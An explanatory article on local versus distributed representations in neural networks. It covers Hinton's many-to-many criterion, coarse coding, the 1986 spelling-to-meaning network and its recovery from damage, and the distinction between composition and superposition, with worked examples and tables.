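# Distributed and local representations: Hinton's many-to-many criterion and the reading of neural networks

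## What the many-to-many criterion says and where it came from

A neural network, or any other kind of memory, can hold information in local or distributed representations. In a local representation, each thing has its own element, which represents nothing else. In a distributed representation, many elements represent each thing, and each element helps represent many things. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and his colleagues gave the standard statement of this difference in the 1980s. The difference matters to anyone trying to find out what a network represents, because it affects whether they can understand the elements one at a time.

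### Units, weights and layers

An artificial neural network consists of simple computing elements, called units or, loosely, neurons, and the connections between them. At any moment each unit has an activation, a number that in the simplest networks is either 1 (on) or 0 (off). Each connection has a weight, a number that determines how strongly one unit raises or lowers the other's activation. Each unit multiplies every incoming activation by the weight of its connection and adds up the results. In the simplest case, the unit turns on if the total exceeds a threshold. Units are usually arranged in layers, with the input at the bottom and each later layer taking its input from the one below. The weights store the network's long-term knowledge, because they change only when the network learns, while activations change with every input.

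In their 1986 book chapter *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart give an example small enough to work through by hand. A network receives three-letter strings in which the first letter is w or l, the second is i or e, and the third is g or f. Only *wig* and *leg* count as words, and a single decision unit should turn on for those two and stay off for the other six.

If the decision unit takes its input directly from units for single letters, no choice of weights lets it accept *wig* and *leg* but reject *weg* and *lig*. Let w, l, i, e and g be the weights from those letters and θ the threshold. Accepting the two words requires w + i + g > θ and l + e + g > θ, and rejecting the two non-words requires w + e + g ≤ θ and l + i + g ≤ θ. Adding the first two conditions gives w + l + i + e + 2g > 2θ, but adding the other two gives w + l + i + e + 2g ≤ 2θ, which is a contradiction.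 A middle layer with one unit for the pair *wi* and one for the pair *le* solves the problem. Suppose these two units and the g unit each have a weight of 1 to the decision unit, and the threshold is 1.5. Then *wig* turns on two of the three units and gets a total of 2, while *weg* turns on only the g unit and gets a total of 1.

### One-to-one and many-to-many

Hinton and colleagues begin with the simplest way for a network like this to represent a set of things, which is to use one unit for each thing. They call this a local representation and grant that it is easy to understand, since the layout of the network mirrors the layout of the knowledge in it. In their alternative, each thing corresponds to a pattern of activity over many units, and "each computing element is involved in representing many different entities."

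Whatever a network represents or stores, be it a word, a face or a fact, can go by the name of a content. Here are four contents and four units in a local representation:

| Content | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | on | | | |
| dog | | on | | |
| horse | | | on | |
| cow | | | | on |

And here are the same contents and units in a distributed one:

| Content | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
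|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | on | on | | |
| dog | | on | on | |
| horse | | | on | on |
| cow | on | | | on |

Each row shows which units represent a content, and each column shows which contents a unit helps represent. The first table has one entry in every row and every column, so the relation is one-to-one. The second has two in every row and every column, so the relation is many-to-many. The many-to-many criterion requires both that each content is represented by many units and that each unit helps represent many contents. "Many" can be as few as two. Tony Plate's encyclopedia entry *Distributed representations* (2002), as quoted by a contributor to a Lifeboat Foundation (2012) discussion, requires only "more than one neuron" per concept. Four units taken two at a time give six patterns, so the second table could include two more animals without a new unit.

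Several entries in every row of the table are not enough to meet the criterion. Feldman (1986), in *Neural Representation of Conceptual Knowledge*, considered the objection that a brain with one neuron per concept would lose concepts at random, since by his figures about 100,000 neurons die each day. He answered by giving each concept three or five dedicated units. Every row then has several entries but every column still has only one, so the relation is one-to-many. Feldman remarked that all the theories and experiments would look the same as with single units. The copies protect a concept against the loss of a neuron, but each unit still represents one concept, so an observer who finds any one of the copies has found the concept. LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations* explains that the philosopher Tim van Gelder, whose stricter definition comes up with the coloured shapes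 below, distinguished merely "extended" representations of this sort from ones whose contents share their resources.

The columns can fail to match in the opposite way. Hinton (1988), in *Representing part-whole hierarchies in connectionist networks*, points out that cups and mugs look alike and lead to similar predictions, so a network could attach most of its information about them to one unit that is active for either. If each is represented only by that unit, the relation is many-to-one, and the network cannot distinguish a cup from a mug. If there are also units that cups share with bowls and units that mugs share with jugs, the combination of active units distinguishes them. Hinton presents distributed representation as the logical conclusion of this kind of sharing.

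*Symbols Among the Neurons*, a 1985 conference paper by Touretzky and Hinton, describes a working system that shows both halves of the criterion at a more realistic size. The system is a network that applies if-then rules to a small working memory, which holds triples of symbols such as (F A A). The alphabet has 25 symbols, so there are 25³ or 15,625 possible triples, and a local scheme would need a unit for each. Touretzky and Hinton used 2,000 units. They gave each unit a list of six randomly chosen symbols for each of the three positions, so that it comes on for any of 6³ or 216 triples. Each triple therefore has about 28 units (2,000 × 216 / 15,625). Storing (F A A) means turning on all of its 28 or so units. To check whether a triple is present, one looks at what fraction of its units are on. When only (F A A) is in memory, the fraction is 28 out of 28 for (F A A) and about 1 out of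 28 for an unrelated triple such as (C B R).

Because of this saving, the fractions for absent triples rise towards 1 as the memory fills up with closely related ones. The system can then no longer determine whether (F A X) is stored, though it can still rule out (G K Q).

### The history of the wording

The abstract of that 1985 paper already contains both halves of the definition, that each symbol involves activity in many units and that each unit contributes to many symbols. So the 1986 chapter, though the usual reference for the criterion, is not its earliest statement. Hinton and colleagues acknowledge that the chapter grew out of a technical report of the same title, which Hinton issued at Carnegie-Mellon University in October 1984.

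An older candidate is Hinton's 1981 chapter "Implementing semantic networks in parallel hardware", which the Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit's *Geoffrey E. Hinton's Publications* lists first under representation. In a 1984 paper about schemas (mental frameworks with slots to fill), Hinton and Sejnowski credit Hinton's earlier work with representing the filler of a slot by a pattern of activity over many units. This is the first half of the definition, but it doesn't establish whether the second half was also there in 1981. The two-part definition was in print by 1985 and is probably somewhat older.

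Hinton used the phrase "many-to-many" in the 1988 paper, but for something else. There a "many-to-many mapping" is a scheme in which different objects can occupy the same set of units and the same object can occupy different sets, depending on where in a scene the network's attention lies. The same paper defines distributed representation by its two halves and does not call it many-to-many. Hinton's undated slides for an undergraduate course, *Lecture on Distributed Representations and Coarse Coding*, do use the phrase in its present sense. They define distributed representation as a "many-to-many relationship" and give concepts and neurons as an example of the two sides. In 2010 the psychologists Plaut and McClelland, in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, quoted the opening of the 1986 chapter and restated it as a contrast between one-to-one and many-to-many. McClelland was an author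 of both, which gives the restatement considerable authority. It is unclear who first used the phrase in this sense.

Others used the word "distributed" far more loosely. Feldman complained in June 1986 that people applied it to everything from a memory in which all units encode every concept to a model in which two units share the work, and that the word was no longer useful. Van Gelder's 1989 doctoral thesis, *Distributed Representation*, started from the observation that nobody had given a general and systematic account of what distribution is.

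Van Gelder later came to doubt definitions like the many-to-many criterion. His encyclopedia entry *Distributed vs. local representation* says that the usual approach looks for "structures of correspondence between the represented items and the representational resources", then suggests that this approach may be misguided and that the essence of distribution may be some other property. He may be right about the essence, but someone trying to read a network still needs to know which items correspond to which resources.

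### Relative to which contents?

The two tables above have the same four animals down the side. With a different list of contents, the classification could change even if the network stayed the same. Plaut and McClelland insist that a representation is local or distributed "only relative to a specific set of entities."

Their example is the interactive activation model of reading, which McClelland and Rumelhart published in 1981. It recognises four-letter words and has three layers. The bottom layer has units for letter strokes at each of the four positions. The middle layer has one unit for each letter at each position, and the top layer has one unit for each word. The word *time* activates four letter units: t in first place, i in second, m in third and e in fourth. These then activate the unit for *time* in the top layer.

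Whether the middle layer is local depends on which contents it is taken to represent. It is local for letters in particular positions, since t-in-first-place has one unit and that unit stands for nothing else. For words, the same layer is distributed. The word *time* involves four units, each of which serves many words. The unit for t-in-first-place is also active for *tide* and *tame*, and the one for e-in-fourth-place is also active for *blue*. For letters regardless of position, the relation is one-to-many, because, as Hinton notes, the model needs a separate unit for H in each of the four places. Feldman's spare copies are also one-to-many, but here each copy responds to a different position. Hinton calls the network as a whole localist, which is fair shorthand as long as readers remember which contents go with which layer.

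The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers had rejected the second answer in 2009. In his view, the letter layer could count as a distributed representation of words only if the pattern across it did the same sort of job as the word units above. Plaut and McClelland reply that he confuses the activity that a word evokes with the network's knowledge about that word. *Time* evokes activity across four shared units in the letter layer, but the knowledge that it is a word is in the connections of a single unit in the top layer, and without that unit the model would no longer recognize *time* as a word. Their distinction seems right, so a claim about distribution should specify whether it concerns activations, as the 1986 definitions do, or weights.

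Activations pose a harder problem. When the model is shown *blur*, the unit for *blue* also becomes partly active, because the two words share three letters. Even the word layer therefore looks many-to-many if we judge only by which units are active. Hinton and colleagues concede in their chapter that it is hard to distinguish cleanly between local and distributed systems once activation spreads from a local unit to its neighbours. In their account, the local system still has one particular unit that serves as a "handle" for the concept. A name can attach to this unit, and the theorist can use it to keep track of what the parts stand for. Applying the criterion therefore requires recording which contents activate a unit and judging which of them it stands for.

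Whether a representation counts as distributed also depends on the choice of units. Hinton and colleagues expected a brain to have separate modules for very different kinds of content, such as mental images and sentence structures, with distribution only inside each module. They described this scheme as "local at a global scale but global at a local scale." Someone who treated whole modules as the units and kinds of content as the contents would find a one-to-one relation.

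On the slide with his definition, Hinton adds, without elaborating, that calling a representation distributed is like saying that an object is "moving". The natural reading is that both words are incomplete without a frame of reference. A passenger asleep on a train is at rest relative to the carriage and moving relative to the platform. The first line of the slide supports this reading. It is a mock objection that each neuron must represent something, "so this must be a local representation." In a sense the objection is correct, because any network can be called local if the contents are chosen after looking at the units. The unit that comes on for cups and mugs is local for the content "cup or mug", and one of Touretzky and Hinton's 2,000 units is local for its own odd list of 216 triples.

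The distinction is still meaningful even though it depends on the frame, as is also true of motion. Once the platform is the frame, whether the passenger is moving is a matter of fact. Likewise, once the contents are English words, the number of letter units each word involves is a matter of fact. The frame has to come from something other than the unit under study, such as the words a reader knows or the facts a user might ask about.

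### What one unit can reveal

Suppose an observer can see only that one unit is on. In the first of the two tables above, that is enough to identify the object, since unit 2, for example, means dog. It is also enough when units have spare copies. When a single unit stands for "cup or mug", the observer learns the category, and the network contains no further detail.

In a distributed representation, a single active unit usually narrows the possible items without identifying one. Hinton and colleagues treat each unit as standing for a set of items, and the item present is the one that belongs to the sets of all the active units. In Touretzky and Hinton's memory, with one triple stored, a single active unit cuts 15,625 possibilities to 216, and the remaining 27 or so narrow these to the stored triple. Textbooks tend to overstate how little a single unit conveys. In *The Hebbian Network*, a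 teaching text, Wiles, Dennis and Gibson represent a man named Art by the pattern 100100111 and another named Ralph by 110010110, and comment that each component "has no meaning on its own." The first digit is 1 for both men and so cannot separate them, but the fourth is 1 only for Art, so it identifies him when the memory holds only these two men.

All of this assumes that the observer has the table. When a network has learned its own weights, the observer must reconstruct each column by presenting inputs and recording how the unit responds. Plaut and McClelland point out that one can't be certain that a neuron responds to only one thing without testing it on all possible things. A column that seems to have a single entry may therefore be incomplete.

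If each variable in a network had its own neuron, one could list everything the network represents by going through its neurons one by one, as Bau (2024) explains to students of interpretability (the attempt to work out what goes on inside trained networks) in *Geometry of Distributed Representations*. Where the relation between neurons and contents is many-to-many, such a list would miss what the neurons represent together, and it is not even obvious what the contents are. So for any network or memory, one has to settle what the units are, what the contents are and how the two are related, and then ask what an observer can learn from one unit alone.

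## Hinton's 1986 demonstrations: coarse coding and a word-to-meaning network

The 1986 chapter works through two cases in which a network benefits from having each unit help represent many things. In the first, the units represent positions in space. In the second, they represent words, and the network has to get from a word's spelling to its meaning. Hinton and colleagues treat both cases as questions of efficiency, measured by how few units the network needs.

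### Locating a dot with broadly tuned units

Hinton and colleagues consider how a set of units that are either on or off can represent the position of a single dot on a flat surface. They measure a scheme's accuracy by moving the dot a fixed distance along a line and counting the different patterns of active units this produces.

One scheme has a group of units for the horizontal coordinate and another for the vertical, with each unit covering a narrow interval. It needs few units, but it fails with two dots because of the binding problem. Two units come on in each group, and the pattern doesn't show which horizontal position belongs with which vertical one. The problem arises even with one dot if the network should respond to (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂) but not to (x₁, y₂) or (x₂, y₁). No choice of weights achieves this, for the same reason that units for single letters could not separate *wig*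 and *leg* from *weg* and *lig*.

A local scheme avoids the problem by dividing the surface into small zones that do not overlap and giving each zone its own unit. This takes many units to be accurate. A thousand units make a grid of about 32 by 32, so a dot that crosses the whole surface produces only 32 patterns. The accuracy is proportional to the kth root of the number of units, where k is the number of dimensions. In six dimensions, a thousand units can distinguish only about three positions along each dimension. Each unit is also off nearly all the time. An on-off unit conveys one bit of information if it is on half the time, but a unit that is on a thousandth of the time conveys about 0.01 bits on average.

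Coarse coding uses larger zones that overlap. Suppose they are circles of radius r, with their centres scattered at random over the surface. The dot turns on every unit whose circle contains it. The pattern changes each time the dot crosses the edge of a circle, because one unit switches on or off. The dot enters and leaves each circle that its line passes through, so the accuracy is twice the number of those circles. Their centres are within r of the line, in a strip of width 2r. The number of centres in the strip is proportional to its width and to the total number of units, n, so the accuracy a is proportional to n × r.

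With a thousand units on a square of side 1 and circles of radius 0.05, the strip contains about 100 centres and the dot crosses about 200 edges on its way across. Doubling the radius to 0.1 gives about 400 edges. Roughly 8 units are on at any moment with the smaller circles, and roughly 31 with the larger ones. Each active unit locates the dot less precisely when the circles are larger, but the combination of active units locates it more precisely.

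The same argument works in k dimensions. The strip becomes a cylinder around the line, with a fixed length and a cross-section of k − 1 dimensions. In three dimensions the cross-section is an ordinary disc, whose area quadruples when the radius doubles. In general its size is proportional to r^(k−1), which gives the law

a ∝ n × r^(k−1)

Hinton and colleagues apply it to a short edge in three-dimensional space, which takes six numbers to specify. The cross-section then has five dimensions, so doubling the radius multiplies the accuracy by 2⁵, or 32, with the same number of units. In one dimension the exponent is zero, so the radius makes no difference, because an interval has two ends whatever its length.

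In his lecture slides, Hinton presents the gain from coarse coding as a saving in units. Three overlapping arrays of large cells replace one array of small cells, and each small cell is identified by the three large ones that contain it. The large cells are three times as wide, so each array needs a ninth as many cells, and the three arrays together need a third as many.

The law does not hold under all assumptions. Brown and Bäcker (2006), in *Optimal neuronal tuning for finite stimulus spaces*, measured accuracy with information theory and assumed that the stimuli fill only a limited space. They found that narrow tuning is better in one dimension and also in two, where the law predicts a gain from broad tuning. From three dimensions up, they found a best width, beyond which broader tuning reduces accuracy. Hinton and colleagues knew that their law must fail once the zones are nearly as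 large as the whole space, but they expected other problems to arise first. The case for broad tuning is thus strongest when a content has many dimensions.

### The price of coarse coding

Coarse coding improves accuracy but reduces resolution. In the slides, accuracy is how far a point must move before its representation changes, and resolution is how close two points can be while the representation still distinguishes them. With a thousand circles of radius 0.05, moving a single point about 0.005 is enough, on average, to change which units are on. But two points 0.005 apart turn on nearly the same units as one point.

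The contents must therefore be sparse, meaning that few are present at once. If many dots crowd together, each circle contains several, and the same pattern fits many different arrangements. Hinton and colleagues suggest as a rule of thumb that the diameter of the zones should roughly equal the spacing between the dots present at once. For circles of radius 0.05, this means a spacing of about 0.1, some twenty times the smallest distance the code can detect for a dot on its own. If the contents are so dense that the units of a local scheme would be on half the time, coarse coding can only make things worse.

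Coarse coding also restricts what the rest of the network can do with the result. If the effect of a pattern is the sum of the effects of its active units, neighbouring points have similar effects because they share most of their units. Coarse coding is therefore generally useful only where the right response to a point is the average of the right responses to its neighbours. Hinton and colleagues think this is nearly always true of spatial tasks at a fine enough scale. In his slides, Hinton lists the difficulty of attaching very different responses to similar points as a limitation, and adds that the overlap helps with generalization.

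Something like coarse coding appears in current language models. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku determines where to break a line in text of fixed width. The model tracks how many characters the line already contains, using families of features that the researchers compare to place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular part of its surroundings. A count has only one dimension, so by Hinton's law broad tuning would not save the model any units, and the arrangement presumably has some other use. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar looked for the same pattern in three smaller models and four ordered quantities, such as the depth of nested brackets. They found it where a model could compute the quantity from the current piece of text, but found higher-dimensional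 or incoherent representations where the model had to combine information from several places or extract the quantity from the meaning.

### From spellings to meanings

Coarse coding of positions relies on neighbours needing similar treatment. For their second demonstration, Hinton and colleagues deliberately chose a task without this regularity, mapping the spellings of short words to their meanings. A short word's spelling is almost no guide to its meaning. *Cat* and *cot*, for example, differ by one letter but have unrelated meanings. There are exceptions, such as the unpleasant words beginning with *sn* for things people do with their noses and lips (*sneer*, *snarl*).

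Hinton and colleagues set out to show that a distributed network can pair words with arbitrary meanings. This is easy in a local network, where the letters activate one unit for the word, and that unit activates whatever meaning the designer has attached to it. In a distributed network, it seems impossible to give *cat* its meaning without also affecting *cot*, because similar spellings produce similar patterns, which tend to have similar effects.

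Their network has three layers. The bottom layer has units for letters in particular positions, and the top layer has units for elements of meaning, which they call sememes. A word's meaning is a set of sememes. Each unit in the middle layer becomes active for any word in a certain set, such as all four-letter words that begin with *he* or all words with at least two *t*s. The set could not be all words that mean "nice", because the middle units receive input only from the letter units.

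Each middle unit connects to every meaning element that occurs in any of its words. The elements have an adjustable threshold that is always just below the number of active middle units, so an element turns on only if every active middle unit connects to it.

A tiny vocabulary of *cat*, *cot*, *cup* and *hat* shows how this works. Suppose one middle unit stands for words that begin with *c*, another for words with *a* in the middle and a third for words that end in *t*. The word *cat* turns on all three units, and each supports "animal" because its set includes *cat*. The second and third units also support "clothing", because their sets include *hat*. The first does not, because none of its words is an item of clothing, so "clothing" stays off. If *cap* is added to the vocabulary, the first unit must support "clothing" too, and *cat* then wrongly turns "clothing" on.

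### How often a false element comes on

The risk of such errors depends on the proportion p of words whose meaning includes a given element, the number w of words in each middle unit's set, and the number u of middle units that each word turns on.

Consider an element that is not part of the current word's meaning. An active middle unit has w − 1 other words in its set, and the chance that any one of them lacks the element is 1 − p. The chance that they all lack it, so that the unit doesn't support the element, is (1 − p)^(w−1). The unit therefore wrongly supports it with probability 1 − (1 − p)^(w−1). For the element to come on, all u active units must do so, which, if they are independent, has the probability

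f = (1 − (1 − p)^(w−1))^u

If w is 1, each middle unit stands for a single word. In this local case, f is zero, so the network never produces a false element. The question is how much larger w can be before errors become a problem.

With u = 5 and w = 5, if each element occurs in a fifth of all words (p = 0.2), a single unit supports a false element with probability 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 0.59. All five units support it with probability f = 0.59⁵, or about 0.07. If about 24 of the 30 elements do not belong to a word, one or two of them would be falsely supported on average. If each element occurs in only one word in a hundred (p = 0.01), a single unit supports a false element with probability of about 0.04, and f falls to about 10⁻⁷.

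None of this saves any units yet. If every word turns on u units and every unit has w words, the ratio of words to middle units is w/u, which is 1 when both are 5. With u = 100 and w = 200 there are twice as many words as units. At p = 0.01, each active unit now supports about 86% of the elements that do not belong to the word. Even so, all 100 units agree on a false one with a probability of only about 5 × 10⁻⁷. These are some of the values that Hinton and colleagues calculated:

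| Active units per word (u) | Words per unit (w) | Words for each middle unit | f at p = 0.2 | f at p = 0.1 | f at p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 0.071 | 0.0048 | 9.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 5 | 10 | 2 | 0.49 | 0.086 | 4.8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 40 | 80 | 2 | 1.0 | 0.99 | 3.5 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 100 | 200 | 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 4.8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 100 | 400 | 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.16 |

The saving depends on sparse meanings, since the middle units can each respond to many words only if each meaning unit applies to fairly few. At p = 0.1, the network with 100 active units and 200 words per unit would turn on practically every meaning element for every word. Even at p = 0.01, the network fails if the word sets grow much larger, as the last row shows.

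The calculation assumes that no connection is missing, because a missing connection could leave a correct element below its threshold. Lowering the threshold would allow for gaps but let in more false elements. But the calculation also leaves out two things that would reduce errors. A network can learn to adjust individual weights where mistakes are common, and the meaning units can have connections among themselves. If every word's meaning is a familiar pattern, these connections turn a nearly correct pattern into the correct one, which Hinton and colleagues call clean-up.

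### The trained network and what damage does to it

Hinton and colleagues ran a simulation that included both corrections and in which the network learned its own weights. The network had 30 letter units, ten for each of the three positions in a word, followed by 20 middle units and 30 meaning units. It learned 20 words with random meanings, where each element of meaning had a 0.2 chance of belonging to a given word. The units switched on and off with some randomness, and the network settled on an answer over many steps. After long training, it produced exactly the right meaning 99.9% of the time, even though the simple formula gives such poor results at p = 0.2.

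This network has as many middle units as words, so it is no more economical than a local one, but it responds differently to damage. Removing any one middle unit typically made errors slightly more common for several words and did not wipe out any single word. In 10,000 tests with a unit missing, the network got the meaning wrong 140 times. A local network with 20 word units would always fail on the word whose unit was removed, giving about 500 errors in 10,000 tests if all words came up equally often.

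In 83 of the 140 errors, the network produced the exact meaning of another word. This is a by-product of clean-up, because the meaning units may settle on the wrong familiar pattern when the input from the middle layer is incomplete. Hinton and colleagues compare this to deep dyslexia, a condition caused by some brain injuries, in which a person shown *peach* may say "apricot".

They then damaged the network more thoroughly by adding random noise to every connection to or from a middle unit. Its score fell from 99.3% to 64.3%. The starting score was slightly lower than before because they made the network answer faster. On retraining, it improved much faster than it had from the same score during its original training. The damaged weights were still close to a very good set, whereas the half-trained weights had been far from one.

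A similar effect occurs in modern speech models. *Lost but not erased* (2026) describes "adoptee" models that learned one language, lost it while learning another and then learned the first again. They reached 70% accuracy in German sooner than models that had never learned it. The advantage shrank most when the researchers replaced the earliest layers, so most of the useful traces were probably there. Fast relearning shows that something survived, but it doesn't by itself show that what survived was distributed, because a local network with noisy weights would also start retraining close to a good solution.

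### Recovery without retraining

When Hinton and colleagues retrained the noisy network, they left out a few words. Errors on these words still fell substantially, even though the meanings were random and the retrained words contained no hints about the omitted ones. They explain that every weight helps to encode the retrained words, so retraining tends to remove noise from every weight, which also helps the omitted words. In a local scheme, with a separate unit for each word, retraining some words would leave the damaged weights for the others unchanged. Hinton and colleagues therefore call this recovery "a qualitative signature of distributed representations".

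In *Free-Lunch Learning*, Stone and Jupp (2007) turned the explanation into a proof for simple networks whose output is a weighted sum of the inputs. Suppose a network with two weights has learned one output for the input (1, 0) and another for the input (0.6, 0.8). Damage then adds 1 to each weight, so the first output is wrong by 1 and the second by 1.4. Relearning only the second association changes the weights by −1.4 × (0.6, 0.8), the smallest change that corrects it. This leaves errors of 0.16 and −0.12 in the weights, so the first output is now wrong by only 0.16 without being retrained.

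Other damage can have the opposite result. If the first weight goes up by 1 and the second goes down by 1, relearning the second association raises the error on the first from 1 to 1.12. Stone and Jupp found that in a network of two weights, the probability that the untrained association improves is 0.68, averaged over random associations and random damage. This probability approaches 1 as the number of weights grows, provided the numbers of retrained and untrained associations grow in proportion. If the second input were (0, 1), each association would use a separate weight, and relearning one would not affect the other.

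On average, relearning some associations reduces the error on the rest by a fraction equal to the number relearned divided by the number of weights. If a network with 100 weights has stored 100 associations and relearns 90, the error on the other ten falls by an average of 90%. With 1,000 weights and the same associations, it falls by 9%. A large network with many spare weights might therefore show hardly any recovery and still be distributed, so recovery is informative mainly when it occurs.

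Stone and Jupp note that the recovery in earlier simulations was usually small and short-lived. *Grapheme-sememe synthetic word reading*, cybertronai's informal reconstruction of the word network, used a different learning method and a different kind of damage. It found an average gain of only two percentage points, and none when the meanings were independent.

In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) found another way recovery can happen. They taught a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, two sets of facts, A and B, about invented people. They then trained it on facts about new people, with answers that overlapped only with those in B. Recall of A collapsed. As training on the new facts continued, recall of A partly returned, although A never reappeared in the training, and later it slowly declined again.

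According to Palit and colleagues, training on the new facts at first shifts the network's activations for all the old facts in the same direction, towards the new answers. This hides the old facts but leaves the differences between them nearly intact. Once the network has learned the new facts individually, a normalization step, which rescales activations to a fixed size, causes training to reverse the shift. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the shift themselves, the collapse disappeared.

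In the transformer, as in Hinton's 1986 network, facts return without practice because training on some facts affects others. But in 1986, retraining on old words partly repaired random damage to the weights. In the transformer, new training first blocked access to facts that were still stored, then restored it. The recovery of untrained facts implies that they share something with the trained ones, but it isn't enough to tell which process took place.

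### What one middle unit reveals

In the hand-designed version of the word network, with 200 words per unit, an active middle unit narrows the word to 200 candidates but is much less informative about its meaning. When p is 0.01, the unit supports about 86% of the elements that do not belong to the word, and so rules out only about 14%. The word's meaning can be read almost perfectly from the 100 active units together, but hardly at all from any one of them.

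In the trained version, an observer can describe a middle unit by listing which of the 20 words turn it on. Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, recommends describing units this way in networks that store facts about family relationships. Listing the people for whom a unit is active is safer than saying the unit means "old", because the list divides everyone into two groups and avoids the question of whether the network understands what "old" means.

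Hinton adds that a good division helps express the regularities of the subject. A unit that is on for old people is useful because, in the conventional families of his example, husbands and wives are about the same age. An observer might be able to name such a unit. In the word network, the meanings are random and there are no such regularities, so a middle unit's list of words may be the only accurate description of it. Removing the unit causes a few more errors spread over several words, which doesn't give a simpler description either.

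Hinton and colleagues warn that the understanding gained by building a local network by hand, with a label on every unit, "can often be illusory" if the network's behaviour comes from the whole pattern of influences among the units. Their chapter mentions a 1981 model by McClelland in which particular examples of a concept have their own units. The properties that the model assigns to the concept depend on interactions among a potentially very large number of these units, so knowing what each unit stands for is not enough to predict those properties.

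## Sixteen coloured shapes: two different things called distributed

The middle units of Hinton's word network meet the many-to-many criterion, and each one reveals little about a word's meaning. Other codes also meet the criterion but have units that are easy to label. The interpretability researcher Chris Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations: Composition & Superposition*, explains the difference with an example from a 1989 paper by the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe. Thorpe compared four codes for representing coloured shapes with on-off units: local, semi-local, semi-distributed and highly distributed. Olah argues that the codes differ in two separate ways, although Thorpe's names suggest a single scale.

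Each object has one of four colours (red, green, black or white) and one of four shapes (circle, square, triangle or cross), so there are 16 possible objects. Only one object is present at a time unless stated otherwise.

### Four codes for the same objects

The local code has 16 units, one for each object, so a green square turns on only the green-square unit. The number of units grows quickly, since ten colours and ten shapes would need a hundred. Hinton raises the same objection in his lecture slides to giving a big yellow Volkswagen its own neuron.

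Thorpe's semi-local code has eight units, one for each colour and one for each shape. A green square turns on the green unit and the square unit. Ten colours and ten shapes would need only 20 units.

The highly distributed or dense code has just four units. They have 2⁴ or 16 patterns, exactly enough to give each object its own. The choice of pattern for each object is arbitrary. In this example, the digits are the states of units 1 to 4:

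| | circle | square | triangle | cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | 0011 | 1100 | 0001 | 1110 |
| green | 1010 | 0101 | 1101 | 0010 |
| black | 0110 | 1001 | 0100 | 1011 |
| white | 0000 | 1111 | 0111 | 1000 |

If unit 1 is on, half of the objects are ruled out, but every colour and every shape is still possible.

Thorpe's semi-distributed code is a mixture. Olah gives two of its entries: units A and B together mean green, and units D and E together mean square. One way to complete the code is to use A, B and C for colour and D, E and F for shape:

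| Colour | Units on | Shape | Units on |
|---|---|---|---|
| green | A, B | square | D, E |
| red | A, C | circle | D, F |
| black | B, C | triangle | E, F |
| white | none | cross | none |

A green square turns on units A, B, D and E. Unit A alone does not identify a colour, because it is on for both green and red.

The many-to-many criterion gives different results depending on whether the contents are the 16 objects or the eight colours and shapes:

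| Code | Units | Units on per object | Objects per unit | Relation to objects | Relation to colours and shapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 16 | 1 | 1 | one-to-one | no fixed patterns |
| Colour-and-shape | 8 | 2 | 4 | many-to-many | one-to-one |
| Mixed | 6 | 0, 2 or 4 | 8 | many-to-many | many-to-many |
| Dense | 4 | 0 to 4 | 8 | many-to-many | no fixed patterns |

For the mixed and dense codes, these results are based on treating an inactive unit as part of the pattern, which seems fair because an inactive unit also rules out objects. In the local code, red has no pattern of its own. Four units come on for red objects, but only one at a time, depending on the shape. Simply counting links between units and properties would still make the relation many-to-many, because each of the four units also goes with a particular shape.

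The colour-and-shape code is distributed for objects and local for properties, much as the letter layer of the reading model is distributed for words and local for letters. In *Neural Coding Strategies and Mechanisms of Competition*, Spratling and Johnson (2004) reject the idea that a unit in a distributed code has no clear meaning on its own, because codes made of meaningful features are common.

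### Composition and superposition

In the colour-and-shape code, several units represent each object because the object has several properties, and each unit represents one of them. Olah calls this composition. He notes that machine-learning researchers often mean this when they call a representation distributed, as with word representations in which "plural" or "gender" is a separate component. In the dense code, several units represent each object because there are more objects than units, so unrelated objects have to share units. Olah calls this superposition. The local code uses neither. The mixed code uses both, since colours and shapes combine freely but eight properties share six units.

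In current neural network research, superposition means representing more features than there are dimensions. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) describes it as a subtype of distributed representation. Networks can learn such codes.

Units with graded activations can also give a many-to-many relation without either composition or superposition. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) start with two features, each with its own neuron, and rotate the code by 45 degrees. The first feature then produces activations of about (0.7, 0.7) and the second about (−0.7, 0.7). Both neurons respond to both features, but rotating the code back separates them perfectly. Olah sets this case aside as trivial because the geometry of the code stays the same.

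Composition and superposition affect learning differently. Hinton and colleagues point out that a network that learns that chimpanzees like onions will also come to predict that gorillas do, if the two animals have similar patterns. In the colour-and-shape code, what the network learns about red circles carries over to red squares through the red unit and to green circles through the circle unit. In the dense code above, the red circle (0011) shares both of its active units with the white triangle, the black cross and the white square, but it shares neither with the red square. What the network learns about red circles would therefore carry over to three objects, none of which is red or a circle.

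### Competition for the same patterns

Olah argues that composition and superposition compete for the same capacity. A set of m on-off units has 2^m patterns. If n features can be present in any combination, each of the 2^n combinations needs its own pattern, so n cannot exceed m. But if only one item is present at a time, the units can represent up to 2^m items. Four units can represent either four freely combinable features, such as big, shiny, striped and hollow, or 16 mutually exclusive objects.

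The argument extends to graded units as long as their precision is limited. Under Shi and colleagues' counting bound, four units with five distinguishable levels each can form at most 5⁴, or 625, patterns. Unlimited precision would remove this bound.

The colour-and-shape code has 2⁸, or 256, patterns and uses only 16 of them for the objects. Some of the others could represent a circle with red and green stripes, or a shape of unknown colour. The mixed code has two fewer units, but it can't distinguish some of these extra combinations. For example, red and green together turn on A, B and C, as do red and black, so the code can't tell the two pairs apart.

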